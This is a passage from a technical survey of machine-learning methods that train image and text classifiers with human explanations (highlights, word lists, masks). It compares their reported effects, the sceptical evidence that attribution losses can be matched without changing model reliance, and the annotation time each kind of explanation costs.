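| Penalty on identity terms | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

The penalty removed nearly all of the gap without the loss of accuracy that came with replacement. But most of the improvement is on artificial sentences. F1 on real comments that contain an identity term rose only from 0.692 to 0.697.

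Liu and Avci also tried the opposite instruction, giving a list of toxic words a target attribution of 1. This helped considerably when they trained on 1% or 5% of the comments, but the advantage shrank with more data because the ordinary classifier learned to use those words anyway. A simple rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either classifier when comments were that few, so there was little reason to train a model on the list.

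Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) applied a similar penalty to BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They trained the model on 24,353 posts from the social network Gab, with a list of 25 group identifiers such as "muslim" and "black". To test whether the model still gave those words too much weight, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contain them and assumed that none was hate speech.

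| Training | News articles not flagged | F1 on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.8% | 67.9% |
| Listed words deleted | 89.8% | 63.4% |
| Weak penalty | 83.2% | 69.5% |
| Strong penalty | 90.1% | 66.7% |

The strong penalty protected the news articles as well as deletion did, and it reduced accuracy on Gab less. Kennedy and colleagues attribute this to how they measure a word's importance. Their method replaces the neighbouring words with alternatives proposed by a language model, masks the listed word, and averages the resulting change in the score. This estimates what "black" contributes regardless of its immediate context. The penalty pushes that contribution towards zero, but the model can still respond to "black" in combination with particular neighbours. So the list rules out only the use of the word as evidence by itself, and that rule can hold in every post even though the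 word's meaning varies.

Only some of the results have been reproduced. When Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) reran the experiment in *Reproducibility Report*, the share of news articles not flagged rose from 70.5% to 74.6% with the weak penalty on the Gab data, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. With the strong penalty and training data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues had reported a rise from 92.3% to 95.4%, but Purohit and colleagues found a slight fall, from 91.9% to 90.9%. On the Gab data, a simpler penalty that masks the word without changing its neighbours raised the share to 90.2%, close to the 89.4% originally reported, though F1 on Gab fell from 60.1% to 56.5%.

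### Finding a class's features in images

Since a program can't look up "black wings" in a photograph, a class-level statement about images needs something that connects it to the pixels.

One solution is to train the model to detect the features. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues built networks that first predict human-chosen attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predict the label from those attributes alone. They used the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowd workers had already recorded the attributes of the bird in each photograph, but the records were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with the majority vote for each class. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings. They kept 112 attributes. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure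 of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that voting improves overall performance, but warns that it can make a model less fair.

Sending all the information through the attributes made the network slightly worse at naming species, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5% for an ordinary network. When Koh and colleagues used the same attributes only as an extra prediction task, without the bottleneck, the error fell to 16.2%. The bottleneck did help when they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and changed which background went with which species between training and testing. The error was then 48.2%, against 62.7% for the ordinary network. They explain that many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds and is less tied to any one of them.

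The vote also creates a problem, which *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines. The voted attributes agree with the original records for individual photographs in only about 82% of cases. Some of the disagreement comes from careless records, but some arises because the photograph doesn't show the attribute, as when leaves hide a bird's legs. Yet networks trained on the voted attributes predict them with about 95% accuracy. They can do this by recognizing the species and giving its standard attributes, whether or not those are visible.

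To find out where the evidence for each attribute came from, Saralajew and colleagues trained a network that scores each attribute from a single small patch of the image. With voted attributes, the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes. The network often predicted the colour of the body from the head, because the head identifies the species. With attributes recorded for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%, although they were still only 8% for tail attributes and 4% for leg attributes. However, a standard concept bottleneck model identified 72.6% of species correctly when trained on voted attributes and 58.2% when trained on individual ones, partly because the voted attributes indirectly encoded the species label.

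Another approach is to have people judge features that a network has already learned. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) used a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognize. For each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they chose the five neurons that contributed most to the prediction. Crowd workers saw the five images that activated each neuron most strongly, with heat maps showing where it responded, and decided whether the pattern was part of the object, a separate object, or background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 patterns to be spurious, including the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

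Singla and Feizi turned each judgement about a class into 65 instance-level masks. They took the 65 images in the class that activated the neuron most strongly and used its heat map on each one as a mask. In a check by crowd workers, the judgements carried over to these images with 95% accuracy. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and used more images per feature. In this larger set, 96% of the judgements about real parts of the object held up, compared with 87% for spurious features. The judgements are therefore less reliable for the features that people most want a model to ignore. The method also misses cues with no particular location in the image, and Singla and Feizi give gender and race as examples.

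ProtoPDebug, a method from Bontempelli and colleagues, lets a person correct a model's features directly. It works on networks that classify an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes, each taken from a training image. A prototype for the crested auklet might be a beak or the blue square. The person looks at each prototype alongside the images that match it best and clicks on any that look wrong. The program then cuts out the offending patch and adds it to a set of forbidden concepts, for one class or for all. For example, snow could be forbidden as evidence for "wolf" but allowed for "winter".

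Further training then includes a "forgetting loss", which penalizes each class's prototypes for resembling anything forbidden. One of the similarity measures is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the prototype and the forbidden patch in the network's internal representation. With $\gamma = 1$, the similarity is 0.90 at a squared distance of 0.1 and falls to 0.14 at a squared distance of 2. A matching "remembering loss" keeps prototypes close to patches the person approved. The forbidden set stays in place, which also discourages the model from relearning the blue square later. Bontempelli and colleagues report better results than methods based on pixel masks, with less annotation. But the person can correct a cue only if it appears as a recognizable prototype.

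### Explaining how two classes differ

A description of one class may not distinguish it from a similar one. "White with grey wings" describes both the ring-billed gull and the California gull. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *ALICE*, therefore asked an amateur birdwatcher how to tell pairs of species apart. The birdwatcher answered that the ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while the California gull has a red spot.

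Their system first finds the pairs of species whose images look most alike to the network and requests explanations for those pairs. A parser then extracts the body part from each answer, here the bill, and discards the rest. The program crops the bill from every training image of the two species and trains a small additional classifier on the whole images and the crops to distinguish only those two species. The experiment used 25 species with 15 images each.

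| Training | Species accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 59.5% |
| Pair classifiers without crops | 66.5% |
| Pair classifiers with crops of random body parts | 64.4% |
| Pair classifiers with crops from 12 explanations | 76.1% |
| Labels only, with twice as many images | 75.9% |

Twelve explanations helped as much as 375 extra labelled images, or about 30 images per explanation. In a second task, recognizing how two people in a photograph are related, each explanation helped as much as about 13 labelled images.

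These figures overstate what the explanations contributed. About 7 of the 16.5 points gained on the birds came from adding the pair classifiers, which work without the crops. The crops also relied on existing marks showing where the bill, eyes and other parts are in each photograph, so someone had already supplied the information that connects the birdwatcher's general statement to individual images. Liang and colleagues suggest using a ready-made part detector or non-expert annotators where such marks don't exist.

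### Negation, irony and mixed classes

A word list ignores context, so negation is an obvious problem. Druck and colleagues' classifier counts words without regard to order, so it gives "wonderful" its full positive weight even in "not wonderful". The reference of 0.9 allows for exceptions, but this kind of classifier has little information for identifying them. Someone could add the phrase "not wonderful" to the list, but would then also have to think of "far from wonderful" and "anything but wonderful".

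Film reviews were much harder for the method than topics. Even with about 44 listed words, drawn from the candidates that the true labels showed to be most informative, F1 was 0.797 on film reviews, compared with 0.954 on baseball and hockey with fifty words chosen in the same way. Druck and colleagues didn't test negation separately, and reviews are difficult for other reasons, such as long plot summaries, so negation may account for only part of the gap.

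Lists of words to ignore handle negation better because they don't assign a word to either class. Their weakness is that a listed word is sometimes real evidence. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty makes the classifier disregard an identity term even when someone uses the term itself as an insult.

Irony is harder still. In "a wonderful way to waste two hours", the verdict depends on the whole situation, and a list of positive terms can't reveal it. Kennedy and colleagues give a related example of implied hatred. A Gab post mentions that Donald Trump was criticized for a crude insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, and adds that he was only telling the truth. Recognizing the prejudice takes background knowledge and reasoning across two sentences, which their penalty doesn't provide. A highlight could at least mark an ironic phrase as support for a negative verdict, though it couldn't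 show that the phrase is ironic.

General statements can also be wrong for some members of a class when its members differ. If 60% of the photographs of a species show black males and 40% show brown females, majority voting would label every female black. Saralajew and colleagues found that voting erases differences of sex and plumage in the CUB data. Sometimes choosing a better feature solves the problem. Ring-billed gulls change colour after their first winter, so colour is a poor guide, but the bill still separates them from California gulls.

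Some classes have no such feature. *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) presents an extreme case, with 100 red points in 25 small clusters scattered among 941 blue points. Each statement about where the red points are would cover one cluster of about four points, so a person would need 25 statements to describe the class. Letting the model select points for labelling doesn't help much either. It selects points near the clusters it has already found, because its predictions for the others are wrong but confident.

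In their alternative, explanatory guided learning, the person chooses the examples instead of the model. A program summarizes the model's current behaviour as a set of rules, usually between 5 and 30. One rule, for example, predicts death for hepatitis patients aged between 38.5 and 48.5 with a blood measurement above 73. The person looks for a rule that seems wrong and supplies an example that contradicts it, and the model trains again with the new example. On the red and blue points, this gave an average F1 of 0.70 over 100 rounds. Letting the model choose the points gave 0.52 or 0.55, depending on how it chose, and having a person supply examples without seeing any rules gave 0.47.

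On most of the 15 ordinary datasets tested, the method did about as well as the alternatives, and on one it did clearly worse. The "person" in every experiment was a program that could see the true labels, and in most runs it picked the worst rule about 90% of the time. Picking the worst rule might be much harder for real users. The model produces the general rules and the person contributes a series of single examples, so the results support showing people general rules more than asking people to write them.

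## The case that matching human explanations need not change what a model relies on

Highlights and word lists often enter training through the same explanation loss. Sceptics point out that this loss measures only how well a model's attributions match the target. If a model can match the target without changing how it makes predictions, the objection applies whether the target came from one review or from a list for the whole task.

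The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. The explanation loss depends only on the output of the guided attribution method. This is true by definition.
2. A model can bring that output close to the human target without relying more on the marked features. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, test this on text. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, test it on images.
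3. Higher accuracy after such training doesn't show that the marks were responsible, because the extra loss may help for another reason. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, test this by replacing human marks with random ones. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, repeat the test with a different training method and get a different result.

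If all of this holds, neither better agreement with the marks nor better accuracy shows that the model has learned to rely on what people marked.

### What last-layer attention leaves out

Suppose a classifier relies on the "8/10" in "Slow start but wonderful ending 8/10", and training pushes the summary token's attention in the last layer towards "wonderful" and "ending". By that layer, earlier layers have mixed information from the rest of the review into the vectors at those two positions. Each vector might be 90% "8/10" and 10% the word itself.

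| | wonderful | ending | 8/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the highlight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attention traced back to the input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The loss on last-layer attention is zero, but nine tenths of the attention still leads back to "8/10". Attention rollout, a whole-network method, computes something like the bottom row by multiplying the weights of successive layers and allowing for the part of each vector that passes through a layer unchanged. If rollout were the guided method, the mean absolute error over these three words would be 0.6.

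Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The derivative of rollout includes a term for the attention weights of the lower layers, so training on rollout directly changes where those layers get their information. The derivative of last-layer attention has no such term. Training on last-layer attention can still alter the lower layers, since they produce the vectors it is computed from, but nothing penalizes them for drawing on "8/10".

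To see whether this happens in practice, they trained the transformer BigBird-RoBERTa on 6,920 short film reviews with highlights, 15 times for each guided method. They measured agreement with the highlights using other attribution methods as well. Two of these, ALTI and DecompX, trace contributions through all the layers and did best in deletion tests of faithfulness on the unguided model. The scores below are the percentage chance that a highlighted word gets a higher attribution than an unhighlighted one, so random attributions would score 50.

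| Guided method | Last-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 |

Guiding last-layer attention towards the human highlights more than doubled the attention's agreement with them, but agreement barely changed for three of the other four explanation methods. For the fourth, ALTI, it rose by 5.5 points, perhaps partly because ALTI's calculation includes last-layer attention weights. Ferreira and colleagues examined each layer and found that only the top layer's attributions had moved towards the highlights, which they call "hacking" the explanation loss. Average performance on other review datasets still rose slightly, which suggests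 that greater reliance on the highlighted words didn't cause the improvement.

Guiding the whole-network methods failed in a different way, since even their own scores barely rose. Ferreira and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ to keep the classification loss low, and at that weight much of the explanation loss remained after training. Larger weights reduced the explanation loss but raised the classification loss, more with rollout than with last-layer attention.

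### Forcing the explanation loss down

Ferreira and colleagues next trained models on the explanation loss alone to find out how low it could go, then trained classifiers under the constraint that the loss stay close to that level. The table gives agreement as measured by DecompX, which no model trained on, and F1 on three sets of reviews. The first set comes from the same source as the training data.

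| Method with a forced low loss | DecompX agreement | Short film reviews | Movies (long film reviews) | Yelp (business reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Last-layer attention | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 |
| Rollout | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Input-times-gradient | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 |

Even a very low loss on last-layer attention did not change DecompX agreement with the human highlights. With rollout, agreement rose by almost 24 points, so what the model relied on does seem to have changed, but F1 fell on all three datasets. Agreement with the highlights also did not predict which models would do well on other datasets.

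The drop to 75.8 on Movies is less clear evidence than it looks. Results varied widely across the 15 runs, with a standard deviation of 15.1. Movies reviews also average 786 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 25 in the training data. On these long reviews, input-times-gradient agreed with the highlights only slightly better in the guided model (61.6) than in the unguided one (58.1). The constraint may therefore have transferred badly to long texts, in which case the drop doesn't show that relying on the right words does harm. The losses of about three points on the short reviews are harder to explain this way. All of these results come from one model and one task, sentiment classification.

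### Shapes behind the dogs

Bassi and colleagues found the same gap between attributions and behaviour in image classifiers. They added a square, circle or triangle to the background of dog photographs, one shape for each of three breeds. They then tested the networks on photographs with the shapes switched, so that a network relying on them would name the wrong breed. The table gives F1 scores.

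| Guided method | Shapes as in training | Shapes switched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.926 | 0.071 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.935 | 0.100 |
| Input gradients, as in Ross and colleagues | 0.851 | 0.299 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.548 | 0.548 |

Bassi and colleagues warn that training on Grad-CAM can produce heat maps that show no attention to the background even when it still influences the answer. Grad-CAM uses a late layer, where each cell combines information from a large part of the picture, so evidence about the shape can reach cells that lie over the dog.

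Layer-wise relevance propagation covers the whole network. It starts from a class score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this down to the pixels. Penalizing the relevance of the background stopped the network from relying on the shapes. The network scored 0.548, which is well below 0.926 but close to the 0.556 scored by an ordinary network trained and tested on the same photographs without shapes. Guiding the whole network therefore reduced performance very little here.

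The choice of target may explain the difference from Ferreira and colleagues' result. Bassi and colleagues penalized the background and left the network largely free to use any part of the dog. The rollout target for text was much narrower, giving every highlighted word the same share of attention and every other word none.

### Attributions that mislead in both directions

Even a derivative that runs through the whole network can miss a dependence, because training measures it only at the training examples. Suppose the feature $x$ is one the model should ignore, and the training examples have $x = 0$, 1 and 2. Let the model's score be

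$$f(x) = x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

Its derivative, $1 - \cos(2\pi x)$, is zero at all three examples, so a gradient penalty is also zero, even though the score rises by 1 from each example to the next.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* for Gaussian processes, a standard way of fitting smooth curves to data. Even if the derivative with respect to the forbidden feature is zero at every training point, the fitted function varies with that feature unless the function is very smooth. They also trained a small neural network on two-dimensional points with this penalty. Its boundary between the classes ran in the right direction at the training points but curved elsewhere, and only strong smoothing straightened it.

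Attributions can also make a model appear to rely on a feature it has mostly stopped using. *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) used images of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, matching a network trained without squares. But LIME, which estimates importance by altering parts of the input, still marked 32.1% of the square's area as important, down from 59.8%.

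HINT, a method that rewards attribution to the digit, raised accuracy to 96.6%, even though the share of the square that Grad-CAM marked rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. The accuracy suggests that the model had largely stopped using the square, although Friedrich and colleagues interpret leftover attributions as a sign that a model still relies on the wrong features.

This weakens the inference from Ferreira and colleagues' first table. DecompX did well in the deletion tests, so its unchanged scores are good evidence that what the model relied on hadn't changed, but they aren't proof. Deleting or changing the features themselves gives more direct evidence. Bassi and colleagues did this by switching the shapes.

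### Random marks on pictures

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a picture, such as what colour a bus is. It can often guess from the question alone by giving the most common answer. The VQA-CPv2 dataset makes such guesses fail because the most common answers in training differ from those in testing.

Shrestha and colleagues studied HINT and a related method called SCR on this dataset. Both methods train the model so that its answer is more sensitive to image regions that people consider relevant than to other regions. The researchers then replaced the human importance scores with reversed scores, which favour the least relevant regions, and with random ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

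| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences among the last four rows are not statistically significant. When the scores are redrawn on every pass, they don't consistently point to the same parts of the input, so the model can't have improved by learning which parts to rely on.

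Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9% with every kind of score, which suggests another cause. Validation accuracy also fell, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%, on VQAv2, a version of the data with the same common answers in training and testing. Both drops would be expected if the extra loss acts as a regularizer, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. A model that is less inclined to give the common answer does better when that answer changes between training and testing, but worse when it stays the same, as in VQAv2.

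Shrestha and colleagues tested this explanation with a loss that uses no marks. It pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the right one. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $p$, this loss and the ordinary training loss on that answer add up to $-\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, which is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so training penalizes high confidence even in the right answer. Applying this loss to a fixed 1% of the data gave an accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as HINT and SCR.

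The human scores had some effect on attributions. Models trained with them based their correct answers on relevant regions more often than models trained with reversed or random scores. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's.

These results concern two methods on one kind of task. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the marks in their sentence pairs, the model became less accurate than one trained on labels alone, so random marks don't always help.

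### The reply from VisFIS

Ying and colleagues agree that a method should have to beat random marks, and they designed one that does. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary task loss. The model should:

- give the right answer when it receives only the marked regions;
- be as uncertain as possible when it receives only the unmarked ones;
- have attributions close to zero for unmarked regions;
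- have attributions that line up with the human importance scores.

They tested it on computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI) and on two sets of photographs (GQA and VQA-HAT). The table gives percentage accuracy on out-of-distribution questions, whose common answers differ from those in training.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, plus practice on random subsets of regions | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
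| VisFIS with human marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With random marks, VisFIS did worse than training on labels alone, so general regularization can't explain its gains. In the same comparison, HINT reached only 38.0% on CLEVR-XAI, which is lower than training on random subsets achieved and fits what Shrestha and colleagues found.

The results for the separate objectives only partly support the sceptics. Aligning attributions with the marks by itself raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.8% to 41.6%, more than any other single objective did. But the full method, which was the most accurate, agreed less with the human scores than the model trained on labels alone, with a rank correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.29.

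Ying and colleagues argue that agreement matters only when the attributions are also faithful. They sorted about four million predictions by how well the attributions passed deletion tests like those described earlier. In the most faithful group, an answer had about a 90% chance of being right when its explanation agreed fully with the human one, and about a 12.5% chance when agreement was lowest. In the least faithful group, agreement had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. Ying and colleagues note that the link between agreement and correctness needn't be causal, since an easy question could lead to both a right answer and a sensible explanation.

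This condition supports much of the sceptics' second premise, since it means that plausible attributions alone are no evidence of good reasoning. Behavioural checks on in-distribution data were also of limited use. Across models, in-distribution accuracy alone correlated at 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Adding measures of how models respond to marked and unmarked regions did not improve the prediction, giving a correlation of 0.852.

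*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) suggests another reason why earlier methods seemed to gain so little from human marks. These models usually receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the picture itself. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, marking that region teaches the model to answer "cow" from evidence of a horse. In the paper's GQA experiments, the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of training questions.

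Reich and Schultz supplied the missing information during training and tested on out-of-distribution questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. VisFIS's gain over an unguided model with the same inputs grew from 1.7 points to 6.3. Plain attention alignment went from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 3.6. Marks matched to the right objects also worked better than marks matched by location alone, which suggests that the marks' content mattered. On VQA-HAT, however, they found no consistent benefit, possibly because its image annotations are sparser and its questions refer less directly to particular objects.

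### Other routes into training

Human explanations may still help when they enter training by another route. The sceptical argument assumes a loss that depends only on attributions, whereas contrast examples and labelled features constrain the model's predictions. VisFIS's first objective also constrains predictions, by requiring the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone. Used by itself, it raised accuracy on CLEVR-XAI to 40.9%, although agreement between attributions and marks fell. Dembinsky and colleagues found that altering the training data with human masks changed behaviour more directly than supervising attributions did.

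Heo and colleagues compared two training methods using the same masks. The first is the gradient penalty. The second searches for the change to the masked area, within a set limit, that most damages the prediction, and trains the network to give the right answer despite it. The table gives each network's accuracy, in per cent, on the group of images where it did worst. The masks cover the background of the leaf photographs, coloured patches beside some skin lesions, and a decoy next to each digit that reveals the answer in training.

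| Training | Diseased leaves | Skin cancer | Digits with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 54.8 | 55.9 | 10.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2 | 60.2 | 46.2 |
| Changes to the masked area | 78.5 | 64.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 76.7 | 67.5 | 95.8 |

Changing the masked area worked better than the gradient penalty on all three. It still fell short on the digits, where the decoy fills half of each picture and the search has too many pixels to cover. Heo and colleagues also tried a variant that calculates a guaranteed limit on the damage such changes can do, instead of searching for the worst change. On the digits, they found that the gradient penalty suppressed the decoy but also weakened the response to the digit, while the variant strengthened that response without fully suppressing the decoy. Adding the penalty to either the search or the variant nearly solved the problem, so an attribution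 penalty can help even where it fails on its own.

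## What each kind of explanation costs to collect

The choice between highlights and word lists depends partly on how long each takes to produce. Most researchers have timed one or the other against ordinary labelling, so the time needed to label an example is the best common unit for comparing them.

### Highlighting compared with labelling

Zaidan and colleagues timed two paid students and two of the paper's authors as they annotated 150 film reviews, in three groups of 50. In one group, the annotators only judged whether each review was positive or negative. In another, they were given the verdict and highlighted reasons for it, and in the last they did both. The table gives the times in seconds per kilobyte of text, and a typical review is about four kilobytes.

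| Annotator | Verdict only | Reasons only | Both | Both, relative to verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15.1 | 23.8 | 23.9 | 1.6 times |
| Student 2 | 6.7 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 4.5 times |
| Author 1 | 9.0 | 14.5 | 17.3 | 1.9 times |
| Author 2 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 60.6 | 2.4 times |

The second student's ratio is much higher than the others, partly because they labelled quickly, at 28 seconds per review. The second author spent more extra time on highlights but also labelled slowly, so their ratio is lower.

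All four annotators were 4% to 38% faster when they did both tasks together than when they did them separately, because one reading serves both. Zaidan and colleagues suggest saving more time by asking for reasons only in the rarer classes, which have the least training data.

The extra time matters less when the label is hard to decide. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared two long answers to a difficult question. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds, or 455 seconds (9% more) when they also marked passages in both.

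In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people took just under a minute on average to judge an item. Explaining their reasons aloud afterwards took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes, about five times as long.

### Labelling words compared with labelling documents

In *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) asked people to judge whether words and short phrases would help identify a topic, and to label whole documents. Judging a word or phrase took 2.82 seconds on average, and labeling a document took 14.31 seconds, about five times as long.

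People judged words faster than documents but didn't find it easier. On a scale where 5 means very easy, they rated documents 4.2 and words 3.8. They still judged words fairly well. A program with access to all the labels ranked the 20 most informative features for each topic, and people found 65% of them. A classifier trained on 50 labelled documents, which take about 12 minutes to label at these speeds, found 38%.

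Druck and colleagues later had three users judge 100 words and then label 100 documents for each of three pairs of topics, an order in which any practice the users gained would favour the documents. Judging a word was 3.7 times faster on average than labelling a document. In one trial, where users told posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, a minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. By the end of the sessions, however, the classifiers trained on words were only 1.0% more accurate on average, so the benefit of labelling words was mainly that the classifiers reached a good result sooner.

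The ratio also depends on what labelling an example involves. Druck, Settles and McCallum (2009), in *Active Learning by Labeling Features*, studied tasks in which every word needs a label, such as marking the rent and the contact details in an apartment advertisement. Users took about 4 seconds to label a feature and 0.7 seconds to label each word of an advertisement. At about 115 words, a whole advertisement took about 80 seconds, 20 times as long as a feature.

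*Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) tested DUALIST, a tool that shows documents and suggested words on the same screen. Users can label either, or type in words of their own.

| Action in DUALIST | Average time |
|---|---|
| Label a suggested word | 3.2 seconds |
| Type a new word | 5.9 seconds |
| Label a document | 10.8 seconds |

Five members of Settles's research group tried it on three datasets, in six-minute sessions. Labelling both words and documents gave better results than labelling documents alone in 13 of the 15 trials. In one of the exceptions, the user typed only four words and ignored all the suggestions. In the other, the user assigned 71% of the words they labelled to a single class, university course pages. Some of those words were poor choices, such as "instructor", which also appears on staff pages.

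Users spent most of the first three minutes labelling words and then turned more to documents. Settles suspects that they had used up the most obvious words. Similarly, when Raghavan and colleagues simulated sessions using people's earlier judgements, asking about words for more than ten rounds added little for news about Hurricane Mitch. Words take little effort to label, but a task may have only a limited number of useful ones.

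### Thirty minutes of highlights and 24 hours of labels

Joshi and colleagues timed highlighting and labelling with crowdworkers. They hired 178 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to annotate 200 short film reviews, with three people per review. The average times were:

- 140.56 seconds to choose a label;
- 110.31 seconds to highlight reasons for a label already given;
- 263.10 seconds to do both.

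Doing both tasks together took 12 seconds longer than doing them separately, so unlike Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, these workers didn't save time by combining them.

The recorded times seem too long. These reviews are short, yet Zaidan and colleagues' annotators judged full-length reviews in 28 to 104 seconds. The pay also suggests shorter times. Workers received \$0.25 per label, and Joshi and colleagues state that everyone earned at least \$16 an hour, which is possible only if a label took 56 seconds or less. The recorded times may therefore include pauses or time spent reading instructions. Highlights cost slightly more than labels, at \$0.30 each, and a worker who did both received \$0.35.

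Joshi and colleagues then used the measured times to compare labelling more reviews with adding highlights to existing ones, starting from 1,000 labelled reviews. In 30 minutes, an annotator could label 13 more reviews or add highlights to 16 existing ones. In 24 hours, an annotator could label 615 more or add highlights to 783. They trained a model on each resulting dataset and tested it on reviews from other sources. On average, adding highlights to 16 reviews (30 minutes of work) helped about as much as labelling 615 more (24 hours).

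This result is partly due to how little the extra labels helped. Small numbers of new labels made the model slightly worse, and a noticeable gain required at least 24 hours of labelling. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the new annotators' work differed from that of the people who made the original dataset. Adding highlights to existing reviews would cause less mismatch because it adds no new reviews or labels.

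Their contrast-set test shows the same pattern. A contrast set pairs each review with versions that people edited to change its meaning, for example from praise to criticism. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which the model judged the original and all the edited versions correctly.

| Extra annotation time | Labels only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 71.8 | 71.8 |
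| 30 minutes | 68.7 | 72.2 | 65.2 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 | 73.4 | 70.7 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 | 73.4 | 78.7 |

Here too, 30 minutes of highlights matched 24 hours of labels, but neither differed much from no extra annotation. With 48 hours, labels did better than highlights. Each figure is an average over only three training runs, with standard deviations from 1.1 to 16.9 points.

The longer budgets are also estimates. Joshi and colleagues timed the 200 reviews and calculated how many a person could annotate in 24 or 48 hours. The 48-hour figure for highlights is especially doubtful. That budget would cover highlights on 1,556 reviews, but the starting set had only 1,000. The results for highlights at 24 and 48 hours are also identical, including standard deviations, both in this test and on the validation data, so the 48-hour result is probably not a separate measurement.

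Joshi and colleagues conclude that highlights suit small budgets and labels suit large ones. Their advice for small budgets rests on small differences between noisy results. A comparison with random highlights would help show whether the content of the 16 highlighted reviews mattered.

### Boxes on images

Annotators can save time on images by drawing a box around an object instead of tracing its outline to make a mask. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* tests how few boxes a model needs. It reports the number of annotated images but not how long they took to annotate, so its savings can't be converted into hours.

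On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, 1% of the training set is 25 images. Training with boxes on those 25 images raised the share of positive attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked nearly as well as boxes on all of them.

The boxes could also be imprecise with some explanation losses. Enlarging them by up to 50% had almost no effect with a loss that rewards the share of attribution inside the box. It worsened results with a loss that pushes the model to spread attribution evenly across the box, because a larger box contains more background.

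These scores measure agreement with the boxes, but the same study also measured accuracy on Waterbirds-100, a set of bird images. In the training images, waterbirds always appear on water and land birds on land, while the test images show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. Boxes on 1% of the training images raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, and overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%.

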